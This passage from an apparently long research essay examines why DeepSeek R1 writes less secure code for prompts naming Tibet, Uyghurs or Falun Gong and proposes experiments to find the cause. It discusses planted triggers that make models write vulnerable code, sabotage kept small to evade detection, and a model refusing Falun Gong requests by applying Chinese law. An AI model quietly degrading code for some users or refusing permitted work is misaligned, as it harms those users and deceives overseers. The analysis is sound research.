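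The same distilled model also raises a problem for the spillover explanation. Rager and colleagues found that a distilled R1 of the same size censored almost none of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected. If political avoidance makes R1's code insecure, a model that has lost nearly all of that avoidance should also have lost most of the insecurity. However, the model may still have a weaker form of avoidance that those prompts don't trigger.

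Newer models can also lose their censorship when they are distilled. Semafor reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the model distilled from it described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared only these two models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and did not report on the security of their code. If someone repeated CrowdStrike's test on CTGT's model and its code was still less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, censorship would be a much less likely cause.

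The best test of the training-data explanation would use obscure places that nobody censors. There is probably even less code connected with Kiribati or the Comoros than with Tibet, and few local developers to write it. If scarce or amateurish code is the cause, a payment script for a bank in Kiribati should be about as insecure as one for a bank in Tibet, whereas if spillover is the cause, mentioning Kiribati should not make the code less secure. Neither CrowdStrike's list nor Booz Allen's includes such a place.

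### Guesses about the client

A request for code leaves out many details, such as how many people will use the program and how secure it must be. Programmers infer these details from what they know about the client, and a model trained on their work may do the same. A bank presumably needs code that is ready for customers, whereas a small community group may be happy with a simple prototype. If R1 takes "run by Uyghurs" to mean a volunteer project, it might leave out protections that it would include for a bank. It could do this without having any preference for other clients over Uyghurs.

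The persona study gives this some support. Gemini's drop in correct answers was about twice as large for developers with one year of experience as for those with seven, and its maintainability scores also fell further. Perhaps it wrote simpler or more heavily explained programs for beginners. Booz Allen's finding that Claude wrote more secure code for a US government agency also fits, since such an agency needs secure code.

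Most of CrowdStrike's examples don't fit the explanation that R1 was writing a quick prototype. The headline result is for an industrial control system and the PayPal script was for a financial institution, and neither sounds like a job for a prototype. R1 also told the user that the script provided a "secure foundation" for payments, when a programmer handing over a prototype would normally say that it was one. The explanation fits the Uyghur community website better, but a football fan club has equally modest needs, and CrowdStrike found less serious flaws in the fan club's site.

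R1 might also treat a client as one that should not get help at all. This would be reasonable when the client is the Islamic State, just as a human contractor would be right to turn the job down. Many countries make it a crime to provide services to a terrorist group, and a working control system could help the group hold territory or hurt people. A Tom's Hardware reader made the same point by asking whether DeepSeek should provide perfect code for the Islamic State. If R1's code for the group is worse for this reason, the large rise in flaws is not evidence of damage from training.

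An open refusal would still be better than quietly writing flawed code. A faulty control system can injure people who live near it and have no connection with the group. After a refusal, users whom the model has misjudged, such as researchers or aid workers, also know to look elsewhere.

A comparable reason would apply to Tibet or the Uyghurs only if the model adopted Beijing's view of them. The experts who spoke to the Post also raised this possibility. They suggested that a model told that a region is rebellious could infer, without being instructed, that it should write flawed code.

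Falun Gong is less clear-cut because it is illegal in China. In a trace published by Booz Allen, DeepSeek V4-Pro noted the ban, reasoned that it should not help an organisation "considered illegal in some jurisdictions", and decided to decline. A model could learn about the ban from ordinary news coverage, but applying Chinese law to a request in English, from a user who might be anywhere, looks more like a result of censorship training. For Falun Gong, then, the model's guess about the client may be partly an effect of censorship.

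In the same report, Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software. The model's trace included a rule against helping with military systems, but it wrote the program anyway. The program tried to load six software libraries that don't exist, and it drew more warnings from a security scanner than any other MiniMax response in that group of tests. This is a single program that Booz Allen selected, and air-defence software is difficult to write, so the rule may have had nothing to do with the errors. If it did, the example supports the broader idea that any rule against helping can make code worse, because this rule was about warfare and not Chinese politics.

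A researcher could separate the model's inferences about the client from spillover by stating in every prompt that the program will go straight into production and that lawyers have approved the client. The gap between Tibet and other clients should then shrink if those inferences cause it, but remain if the word "Tibet" itself triggers something R1 learned in censorship training. Hirundo did something similar with Qwen3-Coder by adding a request for secure code. The apps for a US defence contractor were still vulnerable more often than those for a neutral customer, so that gap is probably not due to the model treating the contractor's app as a casual project.

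### Deliberate sabotage

The last alternative explanation is that someone decided to give certain users worse code. A plausible motive is that an opponent who is refused help can switch to another tool, while one who unknowingly receives flawed code ends up with weaker systems that someone can hack later. DeepSeek is also subject to Chinese law, and the Post's experts listed government directives as one possible explanation.

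The most open case for intent is *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. Its main evidence is a finding it attributes to CrowdStrike, that R1 added vulnerabilities only after its reasoning had ended. According to the brief, this timing points to built-in bias rather than poor training data.

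CrowdStrike described R1 planning a program in its trace and then refusing to write it, but did not report that the flaws in R1's code also appeared at that late stage. Even if they did, that would not show intent, because ordinary refusal training can also take effect at the start of an answer. FDD's brief adds that politically sensitive words could also cause small declines in Western models' code, but CrowdStrike's report has no figures for this. The brief's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which attributes the flaws to "inherent biases" and gives no evidence that anyone at DeepSeek decided to cause them.

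CrowdStrike considers deliberate flaws unlikely, and Booz Allen, which calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, had no proof of them. Booz Allen stresses that the code looked correct and that standard scanners missed its flaws. But scanners also miss many honest mistakes, especially when a program lacks a check it should have, so this doesn't show that the flaws were deliberate. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security points out, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

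American officials have a related fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for extracting users' information. Semafor reports that no solid evidence has ever established this. Finding such a backdoor would not explain a tendency to write weak code for Tibetans, which is a different problem.

R1's behaviour would be a poor way to sabotage code. It often refused requests to write code for Falun Gong, which would alert the people a saboteur would most want to keep as users, and its PayPal script would not run. The worse code also depends on users saying who they are, and one Slashdot commenter doubted that anyone would tell a Chinese AI they belong to Falun Gong when asking for a few lines of code. A more useful trigger would be something the target's prompts contain anyway, such as the name of a program the target is known to use.

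The size of the effect also looks more like an accident than a planted trigger. In *FLOATDOOR*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) modified an open-weight model to write vulnerable code under a hidden condition. This raised the share of vulnerable programs from 11.8% to 49.0%, a rise of about 37 points, compared with at most 8.2 for Tibet. Chen and colleagues' finding that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones also suggests an accident.

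But a small effect could still be deliberate, because a saboteur would have good reason to keep it small to avoid discovery. A tester would need only about 23 responses with the trigger and 23 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise that Loose and colleagues produced. The same chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% would require about 410 of each, and a rise from 22.8% to 27.2% would require about 1,500 of each. Even the smallest of these rises would add 44 vulnerable programs to every thousand, and an attacker may need only one. Later training could also have made a planted behaviour much weaker, or CrowdStrike's phrases might only partly match the real trigger.

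The kinds of flaws in the code could help distinguish sabotage from spillover. A saboteur has to choose examples of bad code, and would probably choose weaknesses that are easy to exploit and hard to notice, so the same few weaknesses should recur in programs for Tibet. If spillover only makes R1 less careful, the extra flaws should be roughly the same mix that it produces on plain prompts. A saboteur could copy that mix to avoid suspicion, so finding it would not clear DeepSeek. But a single exploitable flaw that recurred only in code for Tibet would be hard to explain as an accident.

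## Experiments that would identify the cause

Nobody has shown which explanation of R1's insecure code is right, partly because nobody has measured the effect well enough to study its cause. A good measurement needs suitable phrases, reliable grading and enough programs. An experimenter could then add, remove or work around political avoidance in a model and see whether its code changes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on R1's code, though a few studies have come close.

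### Four kinds of phrase

A good test keeps the same sentence in every prompt and changes only the description of the customer. The descriptions should be of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What worse code than for the neutral customer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Censored | A bank based in Tibet | Spillover, or one of several rival explanations |
| Disliked but not censored | A bank fined for cheating its customers | Hostility |
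| Obscure | A bank based in Kiribati | Scarce training code, or sensitivity to unfamiliar details |
| Neutral | A bank based in Norway | (The baseline) |

An experiment could compare the code a model writes for censored customers with the code it writes for customers who are disliked but not censored. If training a model to avoid political topics spills over into its coding, only the censored customers should get worse code. The Islamic State is the closest thing to a disliked but uncensored customer on CrowdStrike's list, but R1 refused most requests to write code for it, so R1's safety training evidently covers the group. A dishonest bank would be a better choice because models discuss such companies freely.

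The experimenter should check these labels by asking the model direct questions about each name, as Naseh and colleagues did with 30 questions per category. A name that the model discusses openly doesn't belong in the censored group, even if the Chinese government considers it sensitive.

The test needs several censored names and several obscure ones, because a single name such as "Tibet" might affect code for a reason unrelated to censorship. With three of each, the censored names would have the three worst results one time in 20 even if censorship made no difference. With five of each, they would have the five worst results only one time in 252.

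### Grading by attack

Attacking a program gives a clearer result than asking a language model whether it looks safe. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built CASE-Bench, a test with 145 tasks from 51 real software projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code that had once contained a known security flaw and asked a model to rewrite it, without saying that security mattered. They then tried to build the program, ran functional tests and attacked it with an exploit for the original flaw.

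Each attempt had one of four outcomes. It was unbuildable if the program would not compile or start, and incorrect if it failed a functional test. An attempt that passed those tests was correct but exploitable if the attack worked, and secure if the attack failed.

The functional tests matter because a program that rejects every request is safe from attack but useless. Yu and colleagues wrote such a program for every task to check that it failed these tests, and had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before all the programs failed. The same tests would catch much of the hedged code that a simple security scan would pass.

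A study of trigger phrases would need a fifth outcome for refusals. A refusal contains no code, so this scheme would count it as unbuildable. The study would also need to run more than one attack on each program. Each CASE-Bench exploit tests for a single known flaw, so it would miss the secret values that R1 wrote into its PayPal script unless it targeted that flaw.

The prompts must differ only in the customer, because other changes can also affect how secure the code is. When Yu and colleagues added one insecure example to the existing code that models could read, the share of correct but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 percentage points, not much less than CrowdStrike's headline rise of 8.2 points.

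Some flaws have no ready-made exploit, so an LLM judge may still be necessary. The trigger phrase should be hidden from the judge, so software can remove comments and replace customer names in the code with a neutral word before grading. The experimenter can also measure the judge's bias by having it grade two copies of the same program, one with "Tibet" in a comment and the other with "Norway", and checking for a consistent difference between the grades.

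### How refusals can make code look worse

If a study drops refusals before calculating the vulnerability rate, that rate can rise even though no program has changed. In an invented example, a model receives 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard. With the trigger phrase, it refuses 45 tasks, mostly easy ones, and writes the same programs as before for the rest.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
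| Programs, plain prompts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Vulnerable programs, plain prompts | 3 | 16 | 19 (19%) |
| Refusals, with trigger | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Programs, with trigger | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Vulnerable programs, with trigger | 1 | 14 | 15 (27%) |

The rate rises from 19% to 27% only because the remaining tasks are harder. If the model had refused mostly hard tasks, its code would have seemed to improve.

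These numbers closely match CrowdStrike's headline result, but refusals can't explain that result because R1 did not flatly refuse the Tibet requests. Refusals could distort the figures for Falun Gong and the Islamic State, because R1 often refused those requests.

Experimenters can fix this by comparing the same tasks under both prompts. In the example, the model accepted 55 tasks with the trigger phrase, and on those tasks it wrote 15 vulnerable programs under each prompt. When a model refuses a task on some attempts and not others, experimenters can calculate the rate of vulnerable programs for each task and weight all tasks equally.

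### How many programs a test needs

The number of programs needed for each phrase depends on the two vulnerability rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of passing the usual 1.96 threshold. For a rise from 19% to 27.2%, $n$ is about 410. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by Kroiz and Singh, also reports a larger test than its main one, which used an automatic scanner on 282 samples from a public security benchmark. They saw no difference between the trigger phrases and the control. At CrowdStrike's rates, a test of that size would have about a 64% chance of detecting the effect.

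The formula assumes that every program is independent, but five programs for the same task resemble one another. If each task appears under both phrases, the corrected number is at most

$$n_{\text{corrected}} = n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

where $m$ is the number of programs per task. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if naming Tibet has the same effect on every task, and 1 if repeating a task always gives the same result, so that repeats add no information.

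With five programs per task, the number of programs needed rises from 410 to 574 (from 115 tasks) if $\rho$ is 0.1, and to 1,230 (from 246 tasks) if $\rho$ is 0.5. Adding tasks helps much more than writing more programs per task. With 20 programs per task and $\rho$ at 0.1, an experimenter would need about 1,190 programs. CrowdStrike has not published results by task, so the true value of $\rho$ is unknown.

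Such a test is feasible, since running all of CASE-Bench five times with one phrase of each kind would require generating 2,900 programs, and Yu and colleagues generated 49,590 for their study. Six projects supplied 67 of their 145 tasks, and code from the same project tends to have similar problems, so they treated the project as the independent unit in their statistics. A study of trigger phrases should do the same.

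### Adding censorship in increasing doses

The most direct test of whether spillover can happen is to try to cause it. The experimenter starts with an open-weight model that does not avoid political topics and makes several copies. Each copy gets the same ordinary training plus 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300 examples that teach it to avoid one topic. All the copies then write programs with and without the name of that topic in the prompt.

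Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment followed most of this procedure, with doses of up to 30 examples, but tested maths and science instead of code. The training ran on four graphics processors, so a university group could repeat it with a coding test.

Instead of a Chinese topic, researchers could train half the copies of a model to avoid discussing Kiribati and the other half to avoid discussing the Comoros, so that each group serves as a control for the other. Models probably have few strong associations with either country from pretraining. If code for Kiribati got worse only in the copies trained to avoid Kiribati, the avoidance training would be the obvious cause.

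Two more sets of copies would show which part of the training matters. Training one set on ordinary factual answers about the same country would test whether more text on the topic is enough to change the code. Training the other to reason normally before avoiding the topic would separate the effect of avoidance from that of empty reasoning traces, which the Taiwan examples taught together.

The experiment would show that spillover is possible if the gap in code security between the topic and a neutral name grew with the dose, while the copies trained on factual answers showed no gap. A model that censored nearly every question on the topic but still wrote equally secure code for it would be evidence against spillover. To rule out a gap of more than three points, the experimenter would need about 1,300 independent programs for each phrase. The experimenter would also need several training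 runs at each dose, since chance variation in a single run can look like an effect.

This experiment can show how plausible spillover is, but a positive result would not prove that censorship training damaged R1. A negative result would not fully rule out damage either, because R1 is much larger than most models that a university can train, and DeepSeek also used reward-based training. Determining whether R1 was damaged requires evidence from R1 itself.

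### Comparing R1 with R1 1776

DeepSeek has released no uncensored R1 for comparison, but Perplexity has tried to remove the censorship by retraining the full 671-billion-parameter model. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the retrained version, which anyone can download.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 on factual answers that included reasoning, producing R1 1776. R1 censored its answers to about 85% of 1,000 test prompts, and R1 1776 censored none. The two models' scores on three language and maths tests differed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 just under 81%.

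None of the tests named was a coding test, and nobody seems to have published how secure R1 1776's code is when the prompt mentions Tibet. An experimenter could find out by giving both models the same tasks, with and without the trigger phrase. If censorship training caused the gap, it should shrink or disappear in R1 1776, while code from plain prompts stays about as secure as before. If R1 1776 answers questions about Tibet openly and the gap is just as large, spillover becomes much less likely.

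Comparing the gap in R1 with the gap in R1 1776 requires more programs than measuring the gap in one model, because there are four rates to estimate instead of two. If the gap is 8.2 points in R1 and zero in R1 1776, each of the four conditions needs about 770 independent programs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true gap in R1 is only 4.4 points, each needs about 2,900.

Perplexity's retraining may also have changed more than the avoidance. Training on thousands of factual answers about Tibet could remove hostility towards Tibetans, so a smaller gap would suggest that R1's political training made the code worse, but not whether refusal or hostility was the cause. The retraining may have introduced errors too. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with those of the original R1 after forcing it to reason, and GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate 58% of the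 time. Retraining a copy of R1 on 40,000 prompts about harmless subjects would show the effect of retraining alone.

Many users round a model's weights to 8 bits each to save memory. Rager and colleagues found that this brought the censorship back in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The rounded copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the unrounded copy refused. Perplexity's online service used the rounded version until April 2025. An experimenter should therefore ask each copy some political questions before testing the code it writes.

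The rounding problem gives researchers two copies of a model with the same training, but only the rounded copy avoids politics. If the rounded copy wrote less secure code for Tibet and the unrounded one did not, that would be good evidence that the avoidance and the insecure code are connected. Rounding can affect other abilities, so the experimenter should also round an ordinary Llama model and check that the same gap does not appear.

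DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, is a poor "before" version because it is also censored, on about 73% of Perplexity's test prompts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a method that may provide a better second comparison. It removes the parameters most closely associated with R1's censorship and largely preserves the model's benchmark scores. If the gap closed both in a model trained to give new answers and in one with these parameters removed, a side effect of either method would be a less likely explanation.

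Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder comes closest to this test, but the company has not published a comparison with a copy retrained on unrelated material.

### Removing the political direction during coding

An experimenter could ablate a single direction in the model's activations instead of retraining the model, which would change many things at once. They would find the political direction using ordinary questions about politics, then remove it while the model writes code, both for plain prompts and for prompts that mention Tibet.

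If activity along that direction makes the code worse, deleting it should make the Tibet programs as secure as the plain ones and leave the plain ones unchanged. The experimenter has to report both rates, because the gap could also close if the plain programs got worse. If deleting the activity ends the model's political avoidance but the gap remains, this direction is not the cause, though another part of the censorship training still could be.

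In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank found that ablating a direction based only on Tiananmen reduced refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. Ablating a direction based on eight topics together reduced refusals by only about four percentage points on a larger set of prompts. A test of code for Tibet should therefore start with a direction taken from questions about Tibet. Frank's ablations worked best in the middle of the network, at about 40% to 65% of its depth.

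Random directions serve as controls, because removing any direction might change the code. Frank's control directions changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 points, which is as large as the effect CrowdStrike reported on code, so one or two controls would not be enough. With 20 random directions, the political direction would have the largest effect by chance only one time in 21. Each control should also remove about as much of the activation as the political direction does, since a smaller change would have less effect.

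The experimenter could also run the test in reverse by adding the political direction to plain prompts, at the strength that the word "Tibet" normally produces. If that made the code less secure, it would show that the direction can cause the damage without any mention of Tibet.

Refusal may be the wrong thing to remove, since R1 mostly answers with the approved line rather than refusing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* linked a feature to Chinese government positions and tested its effect with 30 neutrally worded questions, such as whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation. Researchers could instead turn this feature up and down while the model writes code. No published study has done this or ablated the political direction during a coding task.

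### Supplying the reasoning

If R1 writes insecure code for customers in Tibet because it skips or shortens its reasoning, giving it a full reasoning trace should fix the problem. The experimenter would give R1 a task in a plain prompt, save its reasoning trace, and insert that trace when R1 receives the same task for a customer in Tibet. R1 would then write only the final program.

The experimenter should also do the opposite and give R1 its Tibet reasoning, with the name removed, on a plain prompt. If R1 writes insecure code when given the Tibet reasoning, whichever prompt it comes with, the problem is in the reasoning. If R1 writes insecure code when the prompt mentions Tibet, whichever reasoning it is given, the problem arises later, when R1 writes the answer.

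Saved traces often contain drafts of the program, which R1 might copy. To prevent this, the experimenter can end each trace just before the first piece of code.

A gentler method is to write the first words of R1's reasoning and let it continue. Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary. This produced both reasoning and a full answer for 97.86% of the roughly 10,000 political prompts that R1 had censored. In 202 cases, R1 reasoned but still refused or gave a stock answer. Naseh and colleagues did not try this method on coding tasks.

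If supplied reasoning closes the gap, the fault lies in the reasoning R1 produces itself, but the cause of that fault will still be unknown. Political avoidance might have shortened the trace, or R1 might have used part of it on the irrelevant mention of Tibet. Repeating the test with Kiribati instead of Tibet would help distinguish these explanations, since Kiribati should cause only the second problem. If the gap remains, skipped reasoning is not the cause, although refusal activity could still affect the final program.

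### The distilled model as a natural experiment

Published results on the distilled model that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama 3.3 already provide a rough version of the before-and-after comparison. CrowdStrike writes that its findings for R1 "largely translate one-to-one" to this model, often with more extreme biases. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled model censored only about 15 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

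Rager and colleagues did find censorship in the distilled model, which refused groups of topics that the ordinary Llama model did not, including Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. But the two studies measured different things. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model would refuse, made six requests about each, and counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half the time, either to write a request or to answer it. Naseh and colleagues measured how often the model censored questions from a large collection, about 90% of which came from Reddit and Twitter. The distilled model could reliably refuse certain wordings and still answer almost everything else.

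If the damage to code were proportional to the share of that collection a model censors, R1's 8.2-point gap would shrink to about 0.01 points in the distilled model, which is far too small to detect. But CrowdStrike found that the biases often grew.

Spillover is still possible if a weaker form of avoidance survives, as Rager and colleagues' results suggest. But it would be odd for weaker avoidance to do more damage, unless the smaller model is easier to disturb.

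The insecure code could also have passed from R1 to the distilled model without the avoidance. The simplest route would be training examples in which R1 wrote insecure code for Tibetan customers, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to include many of those. Behaviour can sometimes pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by altering the behaviour of two teacher models and training student models only on their harmless answers.

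CTGT's July 2026 distillation of DeepSeek V4 Flash, reported by Semafor, suggests that political censorship doesn't transfer easily through distillation. A CTGT member posting as cgorlla gave more detail on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used the DeepSeek model to teach finance to OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Its test then paired questions about China with similar ones about other countries, such as a question about the Great Leap Forward with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a set of human scores.

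On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Every student model stayed within one point of the model it was built from. But the finance training contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects, and subliminal learning seems to work mainly between models that start from the same weights, which the teacher and students did not. R1 and Llama also started from different weights, so it seems unlikely that R1 passed its bias to its distilled version through subliminal learning. However, DeepSeek's training data was much broader than CTGT's and may have included some political answers.

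That leaves two ordinary possibilities. The distilled model may react more strongly to any added phrase, including harmless ones, in which case its "more extreme biases" would have little to do with politics. Alternatively, Llama may have already written worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, before DeepSeek trained it. CrowdStrike's tests of Western models included an unnamed 70-billion-parameter non-reasoning model. If that was Llama 3.3, CrowdStrike already has the data for this comparison and only needs to publish it.

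Results from the distilled model are currently the best evidence against spillover from refusal, but they are known only from a brief description with no vulnerability rates. A researcher could strengthen or overturn this evidence by testing one copy of the model on both Naseh and colleagues' political questions and CrowdStrike's coding tasks, then running the same tests on ordinary Llama.

### What each explanation predicts

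The gap in the table is the share of insecure programs for a censored name minus the share for a neutral one. The added-censorship column refers to a model that does not initially avoid political topics, and the last three columns refer to R1.

Deliberate sabotage is the hardest explanation to test this way. Perplexity's retraining might have removed a planted link between Tibet and bad code along with the censorship, or it might have left the link in place, so neither result would confirm or rule out sabotage.

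| Explanation | Names with worse code | Censorship added in doses | R1 1776 | Political direction ablated | Reasoning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal activity disturbs coding | Censored | Gap grows | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap mostly remains |
| Skipped reasoning | Censored | Gap grows as traces disappear | Gap closes | Gap closes if the trace returns | Gap closes |
| Hedging | Censored | Gap grows, mainly through missing parts | Gap closes | Gap probably closes | Uncertain |
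| Learned hostility | Censored and disliked | Gap grows if the examples are hostile | Gap shrinks if retraining removes the hostility | Uncertain | Gap probably remains |
| Sensitivity to any added phrase | Any kind, in no clear order | No gap linked to the dose | Gap remains | Same effect as random directions | Gap may close |
| Scarce or poor training code | Obscure, and some censored | No gap linked to the dose | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap may shrink |
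| Guesses about the client | Clients that seem small or undeserving | No gap linked to the dose | Gap probably remains | Gap probably remains | Gap may close |
| Deliberate sabotage | Names the saboteur chose | No gap linked to the dose | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Chance or a biased judge | None in a large, blind test | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
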